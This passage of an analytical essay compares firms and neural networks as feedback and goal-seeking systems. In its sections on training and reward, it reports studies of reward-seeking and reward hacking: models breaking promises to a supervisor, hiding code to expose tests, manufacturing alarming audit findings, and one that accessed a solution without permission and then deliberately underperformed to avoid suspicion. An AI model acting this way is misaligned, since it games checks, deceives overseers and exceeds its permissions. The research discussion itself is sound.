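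Beer designed his viable system model around this law. It lists five functions that any organisation needs if it is to survive independently:

- **System One** does the work. In a manufacturer, it might consist of two factories and a chain of shops.
- **System Two** stops these units from disturbing one another, for instance through a shared production schedule.
- **System Three** runs the whole business from day to day and divides money and staff among the units.
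- **System Four** watches the outside world and plans for changes in it.
- **System Five** sets policy and decides what sort of organisation this is.

At every level, each unit in System One is itself a viable system with the same five functions. The beer game has no System Two because nobody is allowed to coordinate the four players' orders.

The model may be most useful for diagnosis. Beer observed that the people in System Five have usually come up through System Three. If System Four is weak, they tend to go back to the operational problems they understand, leaving nobody to think about the future. Beer compared such a firm to a cat with the higher parts of its brain disconnected, which kicks when prodded but cannot plan.

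Beer denied that the model was an analogy, on the grounds that its rules apply to every system capable of surviving. But he accepted that the boundaries of a viable system, and even the number five, were arbitrary. He quoted Ashby's remark that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain for anyone who cares only that the brain takes up space and time. If an analyst can choose the boundaries and decide who performs each function, it is hard to think of an organisation that would not fit the model. Beer listed dozens of applications, from bakeries to government departments, but nobody kept a systematic archive of them, so we can't tell how often the diagnoses were right.

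### Cybersyn

The model's largest trial was in Chile. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, asked Beer to help manage the industries that Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes the system that Beer and a Chilean team set out to build. Factories would send production figures every day over a network of telex machines, 400 of which were already in storage, unused. Software on a single mainframe would compare each figure with an acceptable range and estimate whether a change was the start of a trend or a passing anomaly. Officials would see the results in an operations room and test policies on an economic simulator.

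This was feedback control with a filter. The government would hear mainly about factories whose figures had gone out of range, instead of reading long monthly reports. The plan fits both Ashby's law and Simon's concern with scarce attention.

The team never finished Project Cybersyn, according to Medina (2011) in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, but its telex network proved useful. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt, and the government used the network to find out which roads were open and where fuel and materials were needed. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. The network helped the government survive, but this is weak evidence for the viable system model because people mainly used the machines to send one another messages.

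A second strike, in August 1973, showed that a control system can measure an error precisely and still lack the means to correct it. The government again knew where its trucks were, but it couldn't stop opponents from attacking them. Flores had already concluded that Cybersyn could do nothing about inflation, falling copper prices or the threat of violence. The army overthrew Allende that September, and the project ended.

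### Error in use and loss in training

Training a neural network is also a form of feedback control. The loss measures the error, and the optimiser makes the correction. In a simple case, the numbers are the same as the warehouse's. Suppose a network has one weight, w, which starts at 60, and the loss is ½(w − 100)². The gradient is w − 100. With a step size of 0.5, the weight moves to 80, then 90, then 95. With a step size of more than 2, it overshoots by more each time.

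But engineers normally switch this loop off before anyone uses the network. They need a right answer to compute the loss, and people who ask a network a question usually don't have one. During training, a language model predicts the next word of a text that someone has already written. In use, the word it produces becomes the next word of the text, so there is nothing to compare it with.

A trained network in use is therefore more like the frog than the torpedo. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal "at some time", and the network received those signals during training. A clothing firm that orders too many coats will see the unsold coats in its accounts at the end of the quarter and can cut the price. A trained network in use normally receives no such signal. Developers can restore the feedback loop by collecting users' ratings and training the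 network again, but the correction may come months later.

AI agents, by contrast, can use feedback to pursue a goal. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that fails 12 of its tests. The agent changes the code, runs the tests again and finds five failures. Further changes reduce the failures to one and then to none. The set point is zero failures, the test results are the measurement, and each change to the code is the correction. This is teleological behaviour by the 1943 definition, even though the agent's weights do not change.

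| | Does it measure its error while working? | What does a correction change? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | Yes, continuously | Its course |
| Firm | Yes, but often weeks or months late | Orders, prices and plans, sometimes its routines |
| Network in training | Yes, at every step | Its weights |
| Trained network in use | Normally not | Nothing |
| AI agent | Often, if its tools report results | Its next action |

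The contrast between firms and networks thus holds for a trained network on its own but not for an agent built around one. The agent measures its error on the current task, which is different from the training loss. This measurement may be poor, since a program can pass all its tests and still do the wrong thing, just as a torpedo can home in on a decoy.

Agents also face the problem of delay. An agent that starts a slow job, sees no result and starts the job again is ignoring what it has on order. If agents played the four roles in the beer game, researchers could estimate β in Sterman's equation to test whether the agents took more account of goods on order than the students and executives did.

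### Choosing the target

A torpedo's designers know which way the rudder has to turn to reduce the error. The warehouse manager also knows how to correct a shortage, because ordering cement always raises the stock. When a firm's sales fall, its managers may know the size of the error to the nearest pound and still disagree about whether to cut prices or raise quality. By contrast, when a network is trained, backpropagation calculates the direction of every correction. The guidance comparison therefore suits stock control and cash management much better than decisions about what to sell.

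A firm, unlike a torpedo, can also remove an error by settling for an easier target. If a company aims to grow by 10% a year but grows by only 5%, the directors can try to sell more or decide that 5% is satisfactory. Simon's satisficers adjust their aspirations in this way when success is hard to achieve.

Unlike a torpedo, which usually has one target, a firm has several that may conflict. Suppose the sales director of the cement company wants 120 tonnes in stock, so that no customer has to wait, and the finance director wants 80, to save money. They take turns adjusting the stock, and each closes half the gap to their own target. The stock eventually alternates between about 107 tonnes and 93. Each director is following a sound feedback rule, but the stock never reaches either target, and an outsider might blame the swings on the customers. Cyert and March saw the firm as a coalition of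 people with different aims, so they thought that many firms live with such conflicts by attending to one goal at a time.

A defender of the comparison could add a higher controller that sets the targets for the lower ones, much as a timer changes the temperature at which a thermostat switches on the heating. In Beer's model, System Five does this. But Beer admitted that it was extremely difficult to say who belonged to System Five in any real organisation. Shareholders, employees, managers and customers all have different answers to "What business are we in?" In Chile he had assumed that System Five was the president, until Allende told him that it was the people. Control theory has methods for reaching a set point without overshooting, but none for choosing between Beer's answer and Allende's.

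## Does a firm or a network have goals of its own?

Beer's answer and Allende's were both about whose wishes should direct Chilean industry. That is one meaning of an organisation's "goal". People also use the word for whatever earns a system more money or a higher score, and for the outcome that its behaviour actually pursues. Arguments about firms and networks often slide from one meaning to another, so it helps to name them:

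- **Intended goal:** what the owner or designer wants.
- **Rewarded goal:** what brings the system more money, approval or points.
- **Pursued goal:** the outcome that the system's behaviour keeps working towards when circumstances change.

Suppose a hotel's owner wants lasting profits and pays the manager a bonus for every occupied room. In January the manager fills the hotel by selling rooms for less than it costs to clean them. The intended goal is profit and the rewarded goal is occupancy. The manager seems to pursue occupancy too, but the owner would have to change something to be sure, such as tying the bonus to profit. If the manager then raises prices, the manager was pursuing the bonus. If the manager keeps filling rooms at a loss, perhaps because an empty hotel is embarrassing, the goal was occupancy itself.

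A system can pursue a goal without a conscious plan. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" for any pattern that helps predict what a model will do, even one as small as "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket". Such a motivation doesn't imply a coherent long-term aim or any particular mechanism inside the model. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose similarly when they applied the term to torpedoes. On this approach, a firm has a goal of its own if attributing that goal to the firm predicts its behaviour better than describing its members one by one.

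### Contracts, constraints and bargains

Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that it is misleading to describe a firm as having goals. They saw a firm as a legal fiction that links contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders and suppliers. They thought that treating a firm as a person with intentions was as mistaken as treating the wheat market as one.

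Their theory explains how a firm can appear to want something. Suppose a manager who owns a whole company values a £100,000 office refit at only £40,000. The manager won't buy it, because the whole cost would come out of their own wealth. After selling 70% of the shares, the same manager bears only £30,000 of the cost and goes ahead. The company might now appear to have developed a taste for luxury, though only the manager's share of the cost has changed. Outside investors can foresee this, so they offer less for the shares or pay for audits.

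This kind of explanation works well, but it doesn't prove that the firm has no goals. An engineer can explain everything a torpedo does in terms of its motors and circuits, and the torpedo still homes in on its target. Jensen and Meckling's argument is strongest where a change in one member's incentives explains the firm's behaviour, as in this example, and weaker where the firm keeps doing the same thing while its members and their incentives change.

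Simon (1964), in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal*, took a position between these two. He argued that a decision in an organisation has to satisfy a whole set of constraints, and that calling one of them "the goal" is often arbitrary. For example, a company might mix animal feed from maize, which contains 10% protein and costs £150 a tonne, and soya meal, which contains 50% and costs £350. The cheapest mixture with at least 20% protein is three parts maize to one part soya, at £200 a tonne. The same mixture also provides the most protein for £200 a tonne. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the mixture whether the company's goal was cheapness or nutrition, but could find out if a price changed. If soya became more expensive, a company with a fixed protein requirement would spend more, while one with a fixed budget would sell feed with less protein.

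Simon also separated the goals that guide a decision from the motives of the person who makes it. A buyer may have taken the job for the salary, but uses the firm's requirements on price, quality and delivery to choose between two suppliers. A new buyer with different motives would use the same requirements, which is why a firm's behaviour can stay fairly constant as its staff change.

According to Cyert and March, those requirements come from bargaining. They wrote that individuals have goals and "collectivities of people do not", but they still wanted a theory of how firms come to act as if they had goals. The members of a coalition often compensate one another with commitments about policy. A research director, for example, might accept a smaller budget in return for a promise that the firm will stay in medical equipment. Budgets and precedents then preserve the bargain, so that nobody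 has to renegotiate everything each year. In good years the firm can also give its members more than they need to stay, a surplus that Cyert and March called organisational slack. When a bad year uses up the slack, old conflicts can return.

This account predicts that the goals a firm pursues will change when bargaining power shifts, even if its owners and official purpose stay the same. Jensen and Meckling could accept that prediction, because a bargain is much like a contract. They would have more trouble explaining a group that reaches a conclusion most of its members reject.

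### A board that disagrees with its members

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can have goals of its own, and that some groups are therefore agents. They define an agent as something that has beliefs about the world and goals for it, and acts on those goals in light of its beliefs. To do this, a group must keep its judgements reasonably consistent, which is difficult.

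Three directors might agree that they should build a factory only if two claims are both true. P is that demand will last for ten years, and Q is that the company can build the factory within budget.

| | P | Q | Both P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board can hold inconsistent views even when each director's views are consistent. By majority vote, it can accept that demand will last and that the budget is sufficient, yet reject the claim that both are true. Pettit named this the discursive dilemma.

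A different voting threshold would not solve the problem. Suppose the board uses any rule that counts votes, treats every claim alike, and always accepts either a claim or its denial. If two votes are enough to accept a claim, the board accepts P, Q and "not both", which cannot all be true, because Ben and Carla both accept the last. If two votes are not enough, the board rejects P and so accepts "not P", which only Carla believes. One vote is then enough, so the board also accepts "both P and Q" on Ana's vote alone, which contradicts "not P". List and Pettit proved a general version of this result in 2002.

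The board can avoid contradiction by voting on only some of the claims. It could vote on P and Q and draw the conclusion from the results, in which case it builds the factory even though Ben and Carla both think it shouldn't. Or it could vote only on whether to build, and reject the factory without an agreed reason. A board that has to explain its decisions to shareholders, or to stand by in June what it decided in March, has reason to prefer the first method, and its view on the factory then differs from the majority's.

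A sceptic can reply that the directors' votes still settle everything, and that people chose the voting procedure. List and Pettit accept that a group's judgements depend entirely on its members, but they deny that its judgement on each question depends only on what the members think about that question. This independence is modest, and members can undermine it. If Ben foresees that the board will build the factory, he can vote against P even though he believes it. P then fails by two votes to one, and the board does not build.

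The dilemma can also arise when the voters aren't people. If three separately trained networks voted on P, on Q and on "P and Q", their majority verdicts could contradict each other in the same way. Any group therefore has to solve this problem to act consistently, but the argument doesn't show how often real firms do.

In *A Theory of Organizational Purpose*, Morrison and Mota try to explain why people would want a group agent. Their example is an airport that will take 40 years to build. An investor may doubt that the person proposing it will live long enough to finish it, or could manage something so complicated. A cement supplier has the same doubts and won't plan for thousands of tonnes of orders. An organisation can hold an intention for longer than one person can, and others can rely on that intention.

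Morrison and Mota call an organisation's lasting beliefs and intentions its "corporate mind", and argue that the purpose of any organisation is to sustain one. To do this perfectly, an organisation would need people with authority to act for it, property, the ability to make contracts, a way to deliberate and a way to tell others its intentions. Its staff need not share those intentions. A doctor may disagree with her hospital about birth control, but while she acts for the hospital, she has to act as if she shared its view.

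Even if the cement supplier relies on a contract and not on a mind, as Jensen and Meckling might say, the contract needs a party that can own the cement and will still exist in 40 years. Morrison and Mota set out to describe such a party. They deliberately don't specify which goals an organisation has. A charity and a tobacco company have the same purpose in their sense, so their theory cannot be used to predict what either will do.

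### Why a good training score leaves the goal open

Developers know exactly which goal a network is rewarded for, because they wrote the program that calculates the score. But even a network with a nearly perfect score may be pursuing a goal they didn't intend, because two different goals can lead to identical behaviour throughout training.

A network with two weights can show how this happens. It controls a character in a video game, and its output is

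output = w₁ × (direction of the coin) + w₂ × (direction of the end of the level),

where right is 1 and left is −1. A positive output moves the character right and a negative one moves it left. In every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, so both directions are 1, and the correct output is also 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 give a loss of zero.

| w₁ | w₂ | Output in training | Output when the coin is on the left |
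|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 (moves towards the coin) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 (stays put) |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 (runs away from the coin) |

The starting weights determine which of these rows training produces, and so what the network pursues. The two inputs are always equal during training, so backpropagation gives both weights the same correction every time. If the weights start at 0 and 0, they finish at 0.5 and 0.5. If they start at 0 and 0.6, they finish at 0.2 and 0.8, and the character will run away from a coin on its left.

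In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues found this in larger networks. They trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin at the right end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agents still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end, so their skill had carried over to the new levels without the intended goal. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels reduced the problem, as we would expect from the two-weight network.

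Firms can make the same mistake. A bank that rewards loan officers when their loans are repaid may get officers who judge borrowers well, or officers who lend to anyone with a house. While house prices rise, both kinds will have excellent records, because a borrower in difficulty can sell the house and repay the loan. The bank can tell them apart when prices fall and a sale may no longer cover the loan.

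### Models that aim at the grader

More varied training removes accidental matches such as the one between the coin and the end of the level. But the unintended goal of getting a high score matches the score in every training environment. If a model identifies what its grader rewards and does that, training won't penalize it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. A model can earn high rewards without representing a grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, so they tested whether the model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The hotel owner ran the same test by changing the bonus.

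The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave models false beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles. One set might describe a grader that rewards double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. A second copy of the same model was trained on documents that said the reverse. If each copy used the quotation marks its grader was said to reward, the team could conclude that the model gave more weight to the grader's reward than to the users' preferences.

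The documents needed to describe two opposing preferences. In early tests they mentioned only one authority. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. It therefore behaved as if it cared about EU law. Once the documents set one authority against another, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

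They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the work only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
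|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on style, but results changed little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. In a separate test, training another model to cheat on its tasks raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

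These results are strong, but they are about particular models in particular settings. The tasks were mostly in programming, where reinforcement learning is heaviest, and the versions of o3 tested were not the ones the public used. The invented documents might also have favoured one authority in a way the team did not notice. The effect may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Both results could be right if reward-seeking depends on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning a model has had.

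There are reasons to doubt what a model says about its goals, even though asking it would be easier. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, compares the part of a model that talks to users with Friedrich von der Schulenburg, Germany's ambassador in Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg seems to have sincerely wanted good relations and learned of the German invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky based the comparison on his use of recent models, not on an experiment, but it also describes some firms well. On the day a board votes to close a factory, a press officer may honestly deny that it will close. Morrison and Mota regard corporate governance as the set of devices that keep an organisation's intentions, statements and actions consistent, and such devices would be unnecessary if consistency came easily.

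### How traits spread without a reward

Training can also spread behaviour that nobody rewarded and that the model has no reason to want. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology in 1970. Let s be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait is then

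ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. In other words, a trait spreads if the answers that have it tend to become more likely, for whatever reason.

Suppose a model agrees with the user in half of its answers, and is right in 60% of those answers and 40% of the others. The reward depends only on being right, and one training step makes every right answer 1.5 times as likely and every wrong one half as likely. On average, the answers that agree become 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1 times as likely, and the others 0.9 times. The covariance between agreement and the change in likelihood is 0.05, so agreement rises from 50% to 55% because the answers that agreed were right more often.

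Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice sums. Each prompt included a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right during training, then measured how often the model followed wrong hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. A guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time, so the hint was a useful shortcut for a model that was poor at sums.

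The equation matched the measured changes closely, but that alone is weak evidence for a theory of training, because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms. It would also hold for a firm that promotes its best salespeople each year. If people who exaggerate sell more, exaggeration will become more common among the firm's managers without anyone having rewarded it. For a firm, however, the equation needs a second term, because an honest salesperson can start to exaggerate after seeing who gets promoted, whereas whether a given answer agrees with the user doesn't change when the model does.

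Researchers can't predict which traits will spread without knowing why some answers score better than others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common.

One such pressure may be varied training, which a toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests makes reward-seeking more likely. In each environment, a network can either use a skill specific to the task or think about what the grader will reward. Training reinforces whichever approach earns more reward, and the approach that is used more also improves faster. In a single environment, thinking about the grader wins only if it starts with an advantage or improves quickly. With many environments, what a network learns about graders in one can help it in the others, while skill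 at a particular task may not. In the model, reward-seeking can therefore take over even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. Similarly, an employee who moves to a new department every few months might benefit most from learning how each department head writes appraisals.

That model assumes that every answer is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task doesn't directly help a network that is thinking about the grader. Nobody had tested the model when it appeared. One reader pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, so varied training doesn't favour reward-seeking alone. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

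### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Managers knew that rewards can miss their purpose long before anyone trained a large network. Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) collected examples. Universities hoped for good teaching but promoted people for their research. Doctors were supposed to avoid both missing an illness and treating a healthy person, but missing an illness was more likely to bring a lawsuit, so they had reason to treat when in doubt. Kerr blamed such failures partly on a preference for simple numerical standards, and it is easier to count research papers than to measure what students understand.

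Machine learning researchers call the pursuit of such a proxy reward hacking, and a recent case from Anthropic closely resembles Kerr's example of the doctors. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation by itself, for example by how concerning its findings were, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Scores based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better. They also had to include models with nothing wrong with them, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. A hospital could do something similar for its doctors by checking how many healthy people they treat.

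Other models have been more resourceful. Højmark and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests its final answer would have to pass. One of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models accessed the correct solution without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse one because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The use of proxies is one of the closest parallels between firms and networks. In both, someone who can't measure what they want rewards a substitute, and the substitute becomes less reliable as the system gets better at earning the reward. Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, extends the idea to any system under competition, arguing that competition favours whoever pursues the proxy most efficiently and gradually removes the variety needed for long-term adaptation. Tan doesn't test this argument with measurements,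 but it is consistent with Gwern's account of firms that follow a misleading measure until bankruptcy corrects them.

Professors can limit the effect of their university's incentives. Most know that the university hopes for good teaching, and many give up a little research time to teach well without any reward, because they like their students or take pride in the work. By contrast, a network in training can't keep habits that lower its score, because whenever it produces a high-scoring answer, the optimiser makes similar answers more likely, even if the network also represents what its developers had hoped for.

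Managers could find out how strong this restraint is by borrowing the method that Højmark and colleagues used. A retail chain could tell a random half of its branches that next year's bonuses will depend on new customers, and that head office would personally prefer them to look after existing ones. The other half would hear the reverse. If the branches follow the bonus, their staff are reward-seekers in the same sense as the late version of o3. If they follow head office, the intended goal has some hold on them that doesn't depend on pay. (The chain would have to pay the bonuses as announced, since the staff would otherwise have good reason to ignore the next announcement.)

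### Are corporations slow AIs?

In 2017 the science-fiction writer Charles Stross told a hackers' conference that people worried about artificial intelligence should look at the "very old, very slow AIs" that we call corporations. He had in mind the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that pursues the single goal of making paperclips until it has used up everything else. Corporations have overt goals, such as making electric cars or selling life insurance, but Stross argued that they all share the implicit goal of generating revenue. A corporation usually pursues revenue through its overt goal, but sometimes it tries to change its surroundings so that it receives revenue regardless.

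Stross compared revenue to breathing, but the comparison undermines the conclusion. Mammals die if they stop breathing, but they don't try to breathe as much as possible. A company likewise needs enough revenue, which makes revenue one of Simon's constraints. A company that maximised revenue would sell £10 notes for £9 and soon go bankrupt. A company can also abandon one line of business for another, or settle for slower growth, whereas the paperclip maximiser can't change its goal.

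Kuipers argues that corporations fit a standard textbook definition of an agent, which is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. A thermostat also fits this definition, so it doesn't establish much. His better argument is that a large corporation is distinct from even its most powerful member, since Apple was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers grants that this was a political struggle among senior managers, but he thinks such struggles are how a corporation makes decisions, much as competing signals in a brain determine which neuron fires.

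Jobs's firing shows that Apple's decision was not his, but it may still have been what the winning managers wanted, so Jensen and Meckling could easily explain it. The board that builds a factory against the wishes of two of its three directors is better evidence that a firm is a separate agent, although the example is invented.

Under American law, the intended goal of a business corporation is profit for its stockholders, but directors have much freedom over the goals it actually pursues. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court held that a corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". But Kuipers points out that American courts normally presume that directors act in the corporation's interests unless their opponents prove otherwise. Directors may spend money on employees, the community or the environment if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests. A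 company that owns farmland or coastal property, for example, could justify spending a good deal on climate change. Kuipers therefore rejects the claim that corporations are necessarily psychopaths, though he accepts that many of them behave as if profit were their only concern. He also thinks that a corporation as such can't feel guilt, so any conscience has to come from elsewhere.

Critics of the comparison with AI reply that a company is restrained by its own members. Employees and directors don't all want the same things, and managers may reject a profitable crime against a rival because most of the gain would go to shareholders while they themselves would risk prison. Companies also operate among governments, competitors and trading partners that are as powerful and intelligent as they are. Some, such as the tobacco companies, have behaved terribly towards the outside world. But directors,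 employees and shareholders would all resist a plan that harmed every one of them, whereas a paperclip maximiser has nobody inside it to object.

The critics add that a corporation's choices are too inconsistent for it to maximise any single quantity. For example, if one director ranks three plans A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No quantity can be higher for A than for B, for B than for C and for C than for A. But individual people are also inconsistent, and we still say they have goals. The objection counts more against Stross's maximiser than against List and Pettit's agents, which only have to be consistent enough to act.

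The members' restraint also works best when one person can see the harm and might have to answer for it. When a firm divides a harmful project among hundreds of people, each may see only a harmless piece. Tobacco companies harmed their customers for decades while employing people with ordinary consciences. So the critics are right that corporations are unlikely to pursue a goal that would ruin everyone in them, but this does little to protect people outside.

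Kuipers's boldest claim is that corporations have a drive to survive, because those that protect their wealth outlast those that don't. If Gwern is right that firms can't reliably copy themselves, selection of this kind will be weak. Stross says that the typical life of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20, largely because of takeovers. If companies had a strong drive to survive, they would presumably resist takeovers more. Once a company's sale is inevitable, a 1986 Delaware ruling even requires its directors to stop resisting and get the best price for the shareholders.

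Some boards do resist, for instance with a "poison pill", which makes a hostile takeover very expensive. But directors who expect to lose their positions have their own reasons to resist, whatever the company's goals. Researchers could compare bids in which the directors would receive large payments for leaving with bids in which they would receive little. If resistance disappears when the payments are large, the directors' interests are enough to explain it. If boards resist just as hard when every director would gain from selling, Kuipers's claim becomes more plausible.

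## What happens when the workers are neural networks?

Human traits shape firms. Directors have private interests, and people take years to learn skills and have limited attention. Engineers can now build similar organisations without people by arranging AI agents into teams with managers, specialists and reviewers. If human limits explain why firms look as they do, structures that help people may not help agents. But if agents benefit from the same structures, or fail in the same ways, part of the explanation must lie in the division of work itself.

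### How a team of agents runs

Suppose a hospital wants a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave this job to nine copies of one language model. The copies have the same weights, but software gives each one a written role, a set of tools and its own context window.

1. The software sends the task to the copy whose role is project manager.
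2. The manager looks through the existing files, divides the job into eight parts and assigns each part to a coder.
3. Each coder writes its part and saves it in a folder that the whole team can read. No coder sees another's reasoning.
4. New tasks and messages wait in a queue. When an agent is free, the software adds the next one to its context and runs the model again.
5. The run ends when all the queues are empty or time runs out.

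The manager and the eight coders are identical except for their instructions, tools and contacts.

Some systems copy firms much more literally. OneManCompany, described in *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), has an AI human resources manager that recruits agents from an online market, reviews their work, puts weak ones on improvement plans and eventually dismisses them. The chief executive is the only person in the company. The system succeeded on 84.67% of a set of software projects, 15.48 percentage points more than the previous best. This is good evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the performance reviews helped.

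### Does hierarchy help?

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, tested a company-style hierarchy more directly. Three executive agents plan the work and decide how many others a question needs. A drafter then writes an answer, a reviewer checks it and a specialist helps with hard parts. A final layer puts the answer into the required form. In the flat version, much the same agents discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds. These are the scores for GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three models in the experiment:

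| Test | One agent | Flat team | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |

Across the three models and three tests, the hierarchy beat the flat team in seven of nine cases, and it always used at least 46% fewer tokens. Some of the gain on SQuAD 2.0 came from declining questions that the text doesn't answer. A single agent never declined any of them, flat teams declined at most 3%, and the standard hierarchy declined 19% to 37%.

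Dochkina (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* after about 25,000 runs with teams of 4 to 256 agents. In the main comparison, eight agents worked on complex business problems under four sets of rules, and another model scored the results from 0.25 to 1.

| Rules | What an agent knows when it acts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
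| Coordinator | The role that a coordinating agent gave it | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | What the others said they intended to do | 0.510 |
| Shared | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Under the sequential rules, the agents take turns in a fixed order, but each chooses its own role and may decide to sit out. Under the shared rules, which give agents almost complete autonomy, they all act at once and often duplicate one another's work. Taking turns also beat the coordinator in teams of 16 agents running three other models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, taking turns scored 0.875 and the coordinator scored 0.767.

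Dochkina argues that fixed roles copy a human limitation, because an architect needs years of training to become a financial analyst, while an agent needs only a different piece of text. But in a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when free to choose roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574).

Hierarchy again performed better in a third experiment. Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026), in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, tested teams of up to 50 simulated firefighters, drones, helicopters and bulldozers on 25 wildfire missions. Their system, ORCH, has two kinds of manager. One assigns work that agents can do at the same time, such as searching different areas. The other divides a mission into phases and starts each one only when the last is complete, so helicopters don't fly crews to a fire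 before the drones have found it.

Teams succeeded in 53.1% of runs when a human expert designed their hierarchy, 42.2% when a language model designed it and a second model criticised the design, and 35.2% when a language model designed it without a critic. Four earlier systems succeeded in 6.9% to 13.5% of runs. When models designed hierarchies on their own, they tended to add unnecessary managers and layers.

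### Why the results conflict

"Hierarchy" referred to different structures in the three experiments. In the wildfire missions, the human expert's designs had an average depth of 1.20, where a depth of 1 means that a single manager supervises every worker. Most of the winning organisations therefore had no middle managers. The systems they beat also differed from ORCH in how agents planned, remembered and reported, so structure may explain only part of ORCH's advantage. Wang's flat team talked for several rounds, while Dochkina's autonomous agents acted without seeing what the others were doing.

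The workers differed too. Ji's agents had fixed abilities, as employees do, because a helicopter can't turn into a bulldozer, while Dochkina's agents could change profession between tasks. As we should expect, fixed roles were more useful for Ji's agents.

The best evidence that the task affects whether a team does better than one agent comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, instructions and computation the same. On financial analysis, where agents can study different parts of a problem separately, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a game that required planning a long sequence of steps, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

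Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to a "coordination tax". A single agent keeps everything it has done so far in one context. Members of a team must compress what they know into messages, as managers do when they report upwards, and each has only a share of the computing to reason with. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. The researchers' formula picked the best design in 87% of new cases, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores.

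Extra computation, rather than the executives, may also explain some of the hierarchy's advantage over a single agent in *OrgAgent*. The hierarchy used fewer tokens than the flat team but between 4 and 22 times as many as the single agent.

Results also depend on which model fills which position. In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) changed which agent was formally accountable for the result while keeping the working method the same. The change mattered only when the accountable agent also produced the final answer, because a different model then produced it. The best choice of agent differed between model families. No team beat the strongest single model on quality, although the researchers tried only ten questions for each combination.

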